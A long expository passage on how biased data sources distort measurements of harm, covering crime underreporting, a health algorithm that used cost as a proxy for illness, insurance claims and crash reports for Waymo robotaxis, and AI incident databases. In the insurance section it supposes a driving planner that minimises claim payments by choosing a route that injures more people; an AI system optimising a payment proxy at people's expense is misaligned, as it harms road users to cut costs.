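Akpinar and colleagues also divided each prediction by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but the corrected predictions often picked the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each had ten recent crimes. Victims might report three in one square and none in the other, and dividing by 0.13 turns these into 23 and zero. The simulation exaggerates this noise because the researchers cut the population to one-fortieth to reduce computing time. It also assumes that everybody in a district reports at the same rate, which makes the correction easier than it would be in a real city. Real surveys would also make the correction harder, because most record where victims live rather than where the crimes happened.

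Limiting the data to serious crime helps only if victims report serious crimes at similar rates everywhere. In the US survey figures, reporting rates vary widely even among violent crimes. Vendors also include property crime, and Akpinar and colleagues suspect that Usaquén's low reporting rate is partly due to its larger share of burglary and theft.

Victim-report data also still depend on how police record crimes. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by P. Jeffrey Brantingham in which officers wrongly downgraded or upgraded crimes. Downgrading noticeably changed the prediction model only when it was substantial, but upgrading did so once it added 10 per cent more crimes. So although victim-report data avoid much of the feedback from patrols, predictions trained on them can still send patrols to the wrong districts.

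### Looking for missing crimes without a survey

Few cities have a victim survey as detailed as Bogotá's. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, used only crime records to look for unusual reporting. They used about 1.9 million records to profile 1,058 hexagonal areas of Mexico City, each with at least 30 crimes. Each profile shows how the area's crimes are spread over hours, weekdays and offence types, along with details such as reporting delays. A neural network finds the 32 areas most similar to each area, and the method measures how much the area's profile differs from the weighted average of those 32 profiles.

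The method marked the most unusual 5 per cent of areas, 53 in total, for investigation. Of these, 45 stayed on the list when the researchers changed how many similar areas each one was compared with. The top five all had fewer crimes than their peers. One part of Milpa Alta, a borough on the city's southern edge, had 33 crimes when 60 were expected. But these five areas had only 32 to 45 crimes each, close to the minimum. With so few crimes spread over 24 hours and many offence types, a profile can look unusual by chance.

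The profiles also do not change when underreporting is uniform, as when residents of an area fail to report half of the crimes of every type at every hour. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues compare counts separately, but a low count may just mean less crime. They acknowledge that similar areas with the same reporting problem would look normal beside each other, and that only outside data such as victim surveys could establish underreporting. The method is useful for choosing where to run such a survey.

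Wu and Frias-Martinez tried to predict the crimes missing from crime records. One branch of their neural network estimates the true number of crimes in a census tract, y, from past crimes and people's movements. The other estimates a reporting rate, π, from census data such as poverty and unemployment. Training adjusts both branches until y × π matches the recorded number. To predict the next day's hot spots, the system uses only y.

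Researchers tested a crime-prediction network that accounts for underreporting on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, using several measures of the gap between White residents and Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Compared with a similar network that ignored underreporting, it narrowed the gap by at least 5 per cent in 69 per cent of the comparisons for property crime and 85 per cent for violent crime. Accuracy usually fell. The F1 score, which penalises both missed hot spots and false alarms, dropped from 0.543 to 0.444 for property crime in Minneapolis and from 0.286 to 0.215 for violent crime in Chicago, but did not change for property crime in Chicago.

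Some of that loss may come from the test itself, which counts a tract as a hot spot only if the police recorded a crime there. A correct prediction of unreported crime therefore counts as a false alarm. But the gain in fairness does not show that the estimates of true crime are right. Twenty recorded crimes are equally consistent with 40 true crimes, half of them reported, and with 80, a quarter of them reported, and the network learns only from the recorded number.

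The direction of the change is also puzzling. If residents of poorer tracts report a smaller share of crimes, correcting for this should produce more hot spots there. Minority groups are poorer on average in many US cities, yet the corrected model placed fewer of their members in predicted hot spots. Wu and Frias-Martinez attribute this to fewer false positives, but a false positive here means only that the police recorded no crime. The network may instead have learned that residents of minority neighbourhoods report a larger share of crimes. This is possible, since in one US study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44 per cent of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings. A victim survey in the same tracts could test that explanation.

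## Insurance claims as a measure of harm

Insurers hear about many losses that are never reported to the police, because people who file a claim expect money, while people who report a crime often get nothing for it. Insurers still miss losses that are not worth claiming for, and their files record the amount paid, which can differ widely for the same injury.

### From a loss to a payment

A loss can become a claim only if a policy covers it. Drivers who have only liability cover, which pays other people for harm the driver causes, cannot claim for damage to their own cars. Drivers with fuller cover usually pay a deductible, the first part of each loss, and may face higher premiums afterwards. If the loss is L, the deductible is d and the expected rise in future premiums is p, claiming is worthwhile only when

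L − d > p

A driver with a $1,000 deductible would receive $400 for a $1,400 dent, so claiming would lose money if the driver expected it to raise premiums by $600. Claims data leave out small losses because of their size, just as police files leave out mild crashes.

People who claim against someone else's policy pay no deductible, but they usually have to show that the other person was at fault. A driver who caused a crash may offer cash on the spot so that the insurer doesn't find out about the crash. If the driver is uninsured or flees, there may be no liability claim.

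The size of a payment also depends on more than the injury. Where the law divides fault between the parties, an injured person receives roughly the smaller of the policy limit and

(1 − φ) × (M + W + G)

where φ is that person's own share of the fault, M is medical bills, W is lost earnings and G is a negotiated sum for pain. Suppose two blameless cyclists break their wrists in the same way. One has surgery and physiotherapy for $20,000, loses $12,000 in earnings, and hires a lawyer who obtains $30,000 for pain. The other is retired, lives far from a specialist, gets a plaster cast for $3,000 and accepts $4,000 for pain. The payments are $62,000 and $7,000, so a model trained on them would treat the first broken wrist as almost nine times as harmful.

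For a person in group g with an injury of true severity S, the expected claim cost is

P(claim | S, g) × E(payment | claim, S, g)

The first factor is selective recording, and the second can misstate severity. Either can differ between groups, and the total cost in an insurer's file does not show which one differs.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Health insurance has fewer of these filters, because clinics usually submit the claims and fault seldom matters. But access to care still affects the cost recorded in claims. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, measured this effect in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such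 tools to about 200 million people a year.

The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical cost in the next year. Health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared each score with the patient's actual costs and illnesses in the predicted year.

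The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues report that, in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse test results for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

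The score could predict cost accurately and still be a biased measure of illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If each additional condition added $3,000 to a patient's annual cost, Black patients with an average of 3.6 conditions would cost about the same as White patients with an average of three. A perfect prediction of cost would give both groups the same score, so a better-fitting cost model would not remove the bias.

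Average costs did not reveal this problem. Black patients cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker (1.9 active conditions against 1.2). They also had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending at equal illness, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. In a randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

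To see how the bias affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest:

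| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the share remained well below the simulation's 46.5 per cent. This is probably partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict.

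Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index of predicted health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

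Cost, the original label, was a reasonable choice in some ways. Costs are easy to obtain and well measured, the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But these reasons don't make cost a good measure of illness, and a test against cost alone would have missed the bias.

### Better labels and their limits

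In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) later used a public synthetic version of the hospital data to examine where the cost label fails. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, against an actual average of 1.36, but the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low for the sickest third of the records and too high for the rest. For the 3 per cent with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, it was 4.3 conditions, against an actual 7.7.

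The shortfall was 0.65 conditions larger for Black patients than for White patients, partly because 49 per cent of Black patients' records were in the sickest group, compared with 33 per cent of White patients' records. A racial gap also remained within that group. A model trained on the number of conditions had no detectable average error in any of the groups the researchers tested. This is good evidence for changing the label, although the synthetic records may not reproduce every pattern in the originals.

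Adding more inputs to a cost model can make it worse at predicting illness. Let Y be illness, Y′ cost, X the existing inputs and Z a new one. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that if the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out generally reduces the squared error for Y whenever

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

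Suppose two patients had the same costs last year, but one lives far from any clinic. That patient is probably sicker, because people with poor access to care get less treatment for the same illness. Poor access will also hold down next year's costs, so a model that includes distance will give the sicker patient the lower score. Including distance therefore makes the model better at predicting costs but worse at predicting illness. A developer who has only cost data can calculate the covariance on the right but not the one on the left.

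*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes a similar problem with diabetes. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, and the study treats insurance status as affecting who gets a diagnosis. Adding insurance status to a model trained on diagnoses made it worse at predicting actual diabetes. A different model, which accounted for diagnoses missed because of poor access to care, was well calibrated and more accurate. Information about access can therefore help if the model uses it to explain missing diagnoses.

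The diabetes result also suggests a weakness in the chronic-conditions label, which comes from medical records and so misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, Obermeyer and colleagues underestimated the gap, and a model trained on this label keeps some of the bias.

Care management can change the relation between cost and illness. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) grouped patients in the synthetic data by high or low cost and by high or low illness. Cost misclassified illness at substantially different rates for patients in the care management programme and for other patients. One explanation is that closer supervision leads to more treatment, and so to higher costs at the same level of illness. A model retrained on those costs could then score enrolled patients as sicker because the programme had treated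 them.

Developers may not need a large dataset to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for doing so, and in its tests 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels in the table above. Someone must still propose a label better than cost before the method can identify it.

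### Claims against robotaxis

Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, have used liability claims to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo (2023) announced the first results, from 3.8 million miles without a human driver in San Francisco and Phoenix. Nobody had made a claim for bodily injury. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) gives the rates for property damage as 0.78 claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers.

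The second study covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) reports that its cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles in Swiss Re's data. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with recent cars that have driver-assistance systems.

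Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. If claims occur independently and the baseline is exact, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is roughly 77 to 95 per cent for property damage and 71 to 99 per cent for injury. Swiss Re and Waymo staff wrote the study, and Waymo benefits commercially from the result. Independent researchers would need access to the insurance data to check the result fully.

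Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. They don't require an officer to attend the crash or judge how badly anyone is hurt, and they cover many crashes below the threshold for a police report. In the 2019 US figures, insurers paid for nearly twice as many vehicles in damage-only crashes as police reports covered. A comparison based on claims also uses the same kind of record for both sides, unlike one that compares company incident reports with police reports.

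But claims have biases of their own, and some favour Waymo. Its cars record their surroundings, which helps the company contest doubtful claims that a human driver might lose. Liability claims also leave out crashes that a robotaxi helped cause but for which another driver was legally responsible. Injury claims can arrive long after a crash, so recent miles may look safer than they were unless analysts allow for the delay.

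Other biases make the company's cars look less safe relative to human drivers. People may be readier to claim against a large firm than against a neighbour, and a robotaxi cannot avoid a claim by settling in cash at the roadside. Crashes caused by uninsured or hit-and-run drivers may also lead to no liability claim, which would make human driving look safer than it is. Differences in where people drive could bias the result either way. The first study compared Waymo with private cars insured in the same postcodes, using estimates of their annual mileage, but the owners of those cars also drive elsewhere.

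For these biases to explain the whole difference, people would have to claim against Waymo about one-eighth as often as they do against human drivers for the same damage, and about one-twelfth as often for the same injuries. That seems unlikely, and a police-based comparison that Jang (2026) cites in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* also favours Waymo. The claims are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer insured losses per mile than human drivers, but much weaker evidence about severity, because a stiff neck and a death each count as one injury claim.

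### Pricing the risk, and driving to the price

Insurers set prices from past claims, but automated cars have produced few of them, and the cars keep moving to new cities and getting new software. Jang proposes combining a city's own record with experience from elsewhere. In the simplest version, which insurers have long used, the estimated rate for a city is

Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate), with Z = w / (w + K)

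Here w is the number of miles driven in the city, and K is larger when chance variation is large relative to real differences between cities. Jang demonstrates the method on 648 Waymo crashes reported under the Standing General Order between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles but only 7 million miles of driving, so its Z is 0.115. The overall average is 5.59, which makes the estimate for Austin 6.12 crashes per million miles.

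For a city without robotaxis, the full model gives more weight to places with similar roads, traffic and population. Its median estimate for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 8.28. That median is suspiciously low, since San Francisco, the most similar city in the data, had a rate of 6.98. The formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version in about 99 per cent of the crash reports, this effect multiplies the rate by about six, so including it would raise Boston's median to about 7. An insurer that used the published figure would probably charge far too little.

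The crash counts are also a poor substitute for claims. Waymo had about 5.6 reportable crashes per million miles in these data, but only 0.43 liability claims per million miles in the Swiss Re study. Jang says insurers would need to use actual claims. They would also need to model payment size, because the expected cost of claims is their frequency multiplied by their average cost, and Jang models only frequency.

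An insurance premium based on claims gives an operator of self-driving cars a financial reason to reduce claims, and the operator could include their expected cost in the car's cost function. In principle, this is how liability should work. If everyone harmed by the cars received full compensation, the cheapest way to drive would also be the least harmful, apart from the cost of precautions. When some people do not claim, or receive too little, the cheapest way to drive may not be the least harmful.

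Suppose a robotaxi can take either of two routes, and injuries on both are equally severe. The first route causes one injury per million miles, 60 per cent of those injured claim, and the average payment is $50,000. The second causes 1.5 injuries per million miles, but only 30 per cent of those injured claim, and the average payment is $40,000. Expected claim payments are $30,000 per million miles on the first route and $18,000 on the second, so a planner that minimised payments would choose the second route, which injures 50 per cent more people.

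Fault rules could distort driving as well. If a car brakes sharply for no good reason and another car hits it from behind, the law often holds the rear driver responsible. A planner trained to reduce liability payments would then have little reason to avoid such braking, even if the braking injured people in the car behind.

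## Incident reports from companies and the news

Private motorists can hide a minor crash from the police, and often from their insurers. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires the companies it covers to report their automated cars' crashes even if nobody calls the police or files a claim. These reports are therefore much more complete than police files, so comparing the two directly is misleading. Editors of databases of other AI failures rely mainly on news coverage, which most failures don't receive.

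### Company reports and police reports

Let λ be the true number of crashes per mile and q the share of crashes that enters the database. With A for automated cars and H for human drivers, the ratio of recorded crash rates is

(λ_A × q_A) / (λ_H × q_H)

Suppose companies report every crash of their automated cars, but the police learn of only 40 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Automated cars that are as safe as human drivers will then appear to crash 2.5 times as often.

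*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a 2018 study by Banerjee and colleagues, who compared 42 crashes that companies had reported in California with national data on human drivers. They concluded that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse in crashes per mile. Part of that gap came from the reporting rules, because California made companies report crashes that caused any amount of damage.

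The Standing General Order had a similarly low threshold until June 2025. For example, a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo estimates that in 45 per cent of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. It says it cannot yet reliably estimate how often human drivers have such crashes. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if somebody is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000.

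The 2025 amendment brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers. But IIHS notes that a company still risks more than a private driver by failing to report, and that a light knock can push the damage over the threshold by breaking an expensive sensor.

The order also does not require companies to report mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system that drives more miles or in more complex places has more chances to crash, so a crash count depends on how much and where a system drives as well as how well it drives. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies publish little or none. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies about why firms share so little crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage,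 and the data can reveal how a company improves its models. Waymo's competitors may be reluctant to publish mileage for similar reasons.

Researchers have to estimate even Waymo's mileage for some periods, because the company announces cumulative totals at irregular intervals. Jang interpolated between these totals to get the 116 million miles in the insurance pricing study, and allowed for a range of 100 to 130 million. The same number of crashes could therefore give crash rates that differ by up to 30 per cent.

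### Scaling the human records up

One way to make the records comparable is to add the crashes that human drivers did not report to the police. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, did this in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023) by dividing police counts by the estimated share of crashes that reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of damage-only crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so each reported damage-only crash counts as 2.5 crashes and each reported injury crash as 1.47. Fatal crashes need no correction if the police hear about all of them.

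They also tried a higher figure for damage-only crashes, from researchers who had recorded ordinary people's driving. In that study, 84 per cent of the damage-only crashes that met a $1,500 threshold had no police report, so each reported crash counts as 6.25. The choice between the two figures can matter more than the driving. Suppose human drivers have 100 police-reported crashes over some distance, 70 of them damage-only and 30 with injuries, and a robotaxi fleet has 200 crashes of any kind over the same distance:

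| Share of damage-only crashes assumed unreported | Estimated human crashes | Robotaxis compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | 100% more crashes |
| 60% | 219 | 9% fewer |
| 84% | 482 | 58% fewer |

Even the largest correction may be too small, because it leaves out crashes with less than $1,500 in damage, while the companies' reports at that time had no minimum.

Scanlon and colleagues had no underreporting correction for crashes that involved a suspected serious injury or a towed vehicle, so they used the police counts unadjusted. Any missing crashes make the human crash rate too low, which makes robotaxis look worse by comparison. The error is probably small for serious injuries, since police files miss few of them, but it could be larger for tow-aways.

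Other choices affect the human benchmark. A robotaxi company reports every crash that involves one of its cars, so the human benchmark must count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If 100 crashes involve 180 cars, a rate based on crashes understates human drivers' involvement by almost half. Scanlon and colleagues also left out motorways and heavy vehicles, because commercial robotaxis at the time were passenger cars that used only surface streets. They warn that some California police agencies send the state only some of their damage-only reports, or none, which may make the benchmarks for San Francisco and Los Angeles too low.

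*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human benchmarks. It divided crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than human drivers. This is weak evidence for the rare types, because a real difference may not be detectable in so few crashes. Waymo has since extended its comparison to more than 220 million miles. Axios reported in *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (July 2026) that Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, and 93 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

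The pedestrian figure may be slightly too low. If Waymo's benchmark uses an underreporting rate of 32 per cent for these crashes instead of the 49 per cent from NHTSA's telephone survey, it includes too few crashes by human drivers, and the true reduction is about 95 per cent.

### Cutting the company records down

Scaling up assumes that the crashes human drivers fail to report resemble the minor ones that robotaxi companies do report. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS avoided this assumption by removing company reports until the rest resembled a police file. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 incidents because many reports were duplicates. For instance, General Motors filed its own report for each crash of its subsidiary Cruise, and the contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers did the same for Waymo.

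The team then removed two incidents with unusable descriptions and 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. The researchers read the company's account of each of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no costly sensors and no well-known company's name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

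Of the 736 crashes, 159 (22 per cent) were judged definitely or possibly worth reporting to the police. The share was 83 per cent for head-on crashes, 15 per cent for crashes with pedestrians and 7 per cent for crashes in reverse. The pedestrian share is low partly because the order requires companies to report crashes with vulnerable road users however slight the contact.

Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. That is 1.3 per million miles, 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The overall rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

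At the human crash rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 200 police-reported crashes. Waymo had 64, and chance variation in that count gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 59 to 75 per cent for the reduction. The researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable is a larger source of uncertainty, but they would have had to miss two-thirds of the reportable crashes to erase the difference. They may have missed some, since the police had some involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable, or about 90 crashes across all companies. Even if all of those crashes should be counted and Waymo had a proportionate share of them, its rate would still be about half the human rate.

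The two methods make opposite adjustments, and both give results that strongly favour Waymo. They are not independent, however, because both use Waymo's mileage and its reports to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that reading every account by hand is too slow for a growing industry.

### Tows, empty cars and operators' wording

Removing minor crashes does not correct errors in the details of the remaining ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined these details in 2,450 incidents from all the companies that file under the order. The study compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it does not require mileage data. Its data on human drivers' crashes come from CRSS for 2021 to 2024, and 828 of the companies' incidents occurred in those years.

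Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a severe crash. In the company reports, a tow truck removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and removed the other party's vehicle in 159. Damage is an unlikely explanation, because the automated car was usually stationary when the other vehicle hit it. Fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, perhaps because a bump has knocked a sensor out of line. The number of "severe" crashes therefore depends heavily on which tows count:

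| Definition of a severe crash | Crashes, out of 2,450 |
|---|---|
| Injury graded B or worse, an airbag, or any tow | 1,052 |
| Injury graded B or worse, an airbag, or a tow of the other vehicle | 384 |
| Injury graded B or worse, or an airbag | 319 |

When any tow counted toward severity, the share of severe crashes that happened in reverse was 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes remained when only tows of the other vehicle counted. A harm model trained with tows as its label would rate gentle reversing bumps among a driverless car's more harmful crashes.

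Companies also describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote" even when nobody was in the driver's seat. A researcher who selects "None" gets 456 crashes from the comparison period, 455 of them Waymo's. Including the remote category raises the total to 576, 79 per cent of them Waymo's. Neither choice is clearly right, because a remote operator may have been steering. An analyst could easily mistake the narrower selection for the whole industry.

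Empty cars cause another error. When a human driver crashes, at least one person is in the car, but 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a robotaxi with nobody inside. Jang compared the share of crashes with any injury:

| | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|
| Robotaxi empty | 13.8% |
| Robotaxi occupied | 43.8% |
| All driverless crashes | 28.1% |
| Human drivers | 65.6% |

The apparent gap in severity between human and driverless crashes is 37.5 percentage points, but it shrinks to 21.8 points when the robotaxi had passengers. Empty cars thus account for about 42 per cent of the gap. This estimate is rough because only 80 of the crashes involved an occupied robotaxi, and trips with passengers may differ in speed and route from trips to collect them.

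Empty cars reduce the number of people hurt, so their crashes belong in a count of total harm. But including those crashes is misleading in a harm estimate that a planner will use with passengers on board. A model trained on all the driverless crashes without a variable for occupancy would put the chance of injury at 28 per cent, about a third below the figure for occupied cars.

Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the operators' written accounts. Jang instructed it to decide from the points of contact, and never from fault, whether the automated car had struck the other vehicle or been struck by it. According to the damage locations that companies entered in separate fields, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model identified only 7 of these, and its estimate of how often automated cars struck other vehicles was 4.1 per cent instead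 of 10.7 per cent. Jang attributes the error to the operators' framing of events.

The written accounts also omit facts. Jang found that they did not mention the airbag in 20 of 112 crashes in which one deployed, or the police in 237 of the 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form. When Jang changed only the operator's name, the model's judgement of whether the crash was worth reporting changed in 14 per cent of cases. A developer who uses a language model to turn such accounts into training labels could therefore teach a planner the operators' version of events.

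For rear-end crashes, Jang relied on the separate fields instead. In severe ones, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them from behind (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often. Those figures imply a ratio of 0.09/0.60, or 0.15, close to Jang's. They also make it unlikely that the ratio is low because robotaxis brake abruptly and get hit more often.

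### From an AI failure to a database entry

Few other AI products have anything like the Standing General Order, so researchers who study the harm they do rely mainly on public incident databases. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the intergovernmental economic organisation OECD, had 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to one. Both figures come from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, who describe six filters between a harm and an entry:

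1. Detection: somebody must be able to notice the harm.
2. Attribution: somebody must recognise that an AI system contributed to it.
3. Recording: somebody must make a record, and the record must survive.
4. Disclosure: the record must reach a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database must pick up the report.
6. Scope: the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

A fatal robotaxi crash easily passes all six. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Applicants there may see only a refusal, nobody can afford a lawsuit, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

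A case enters the database only if it passes all six filters, so modest differences in the chance of passing each one multiply. If cases of one type of harm that reach a filter have a 90 per cent chance of passing it, 53 per cent enter the database. If the chance is 50 per cent for another type, 1.6 per cent do. The database over-represents the first type relative to the second by a factor of 34.

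The entries also differ in how much they cover. The OECD's software groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so later coverage of the same event can create a second incident. The AI Incident Database's human editors sometimes combine many cases in one entry. Counting entries therefore counts some events more than once and treats injuries to many people as a single case.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared monthly self-driving car incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database with the crashes that companies had to report to California between January 2019 and February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.20.

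The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Abraham and colleagues treat California's reports as the closest thing to the truth. That is reasonable for the number of crashes but less so for harm, because the state counts a scraped bumper the same as a death. News editors choose severe crashes, so some of the disagreement between the news and state counts may reflect severity. The comparison shows that news-based counts are a poor guide to how often these cars crash, but it does not show how well they track the amount of injury.

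Media attention also changes over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal air accident rose from 1996 to 2017 as accidents became rarer. A database built from that coverage could show little improvement in safety, or even a decline, while flying became safer.

Incident databases can also influence the news coverage they draw on. A blog post on the AI Incident Database's site called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, under a headline that attributed the finding to a "study". Databases can then log articles like this as new reports, and the OECD's monitor does include stories about trends as well as individual events.

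Abraham and colleagues tried to remove the effect of public attention on counts of reported deepfake incidents by including Google searches for "deepfake" in a regression. The adjusted series showed a lasting rise from March 2022, whereas the raw counts surged in 2023. Serious incidents also cause people to search, so the adjustment may remove some of the harm from the data along with the effect of publicity. The researchers also had no count of how many deepfakes people make, so they used the popularity of eight open-source programs instead.

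### Incidents per use

An exposure-adjusted rate divides harm by the number of opportunities for it, such as miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha and colleagues calculated one for US conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. Different sources gave very different trends:

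| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm count from the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold rise |
| Harm count from the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates and trend stories | 1 | 4 | 4-fold rise |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold rise |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | Fall of almost half |

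The large rise in the first row comes almost entirely from two 2025 entries that summarise many cases. One concerns an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

To estimate the last two rows, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the number of weekly US chatbot users by 0.15 per cent, OpenAI's figure for users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then applied rates of undesirable responses derived from OpenAI's tests of successive models. These rates were about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent for the next two months and 8 per cent after that. They assumed that other companies' chatbots had the same rates, including companion apps designed to agree with their users. The fall in the rate therefore depends heavily on one company's assessment of its own products. Even if that assessment is right, the number of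 harmful conversations rose, because use grew faster than the chatbots improved.

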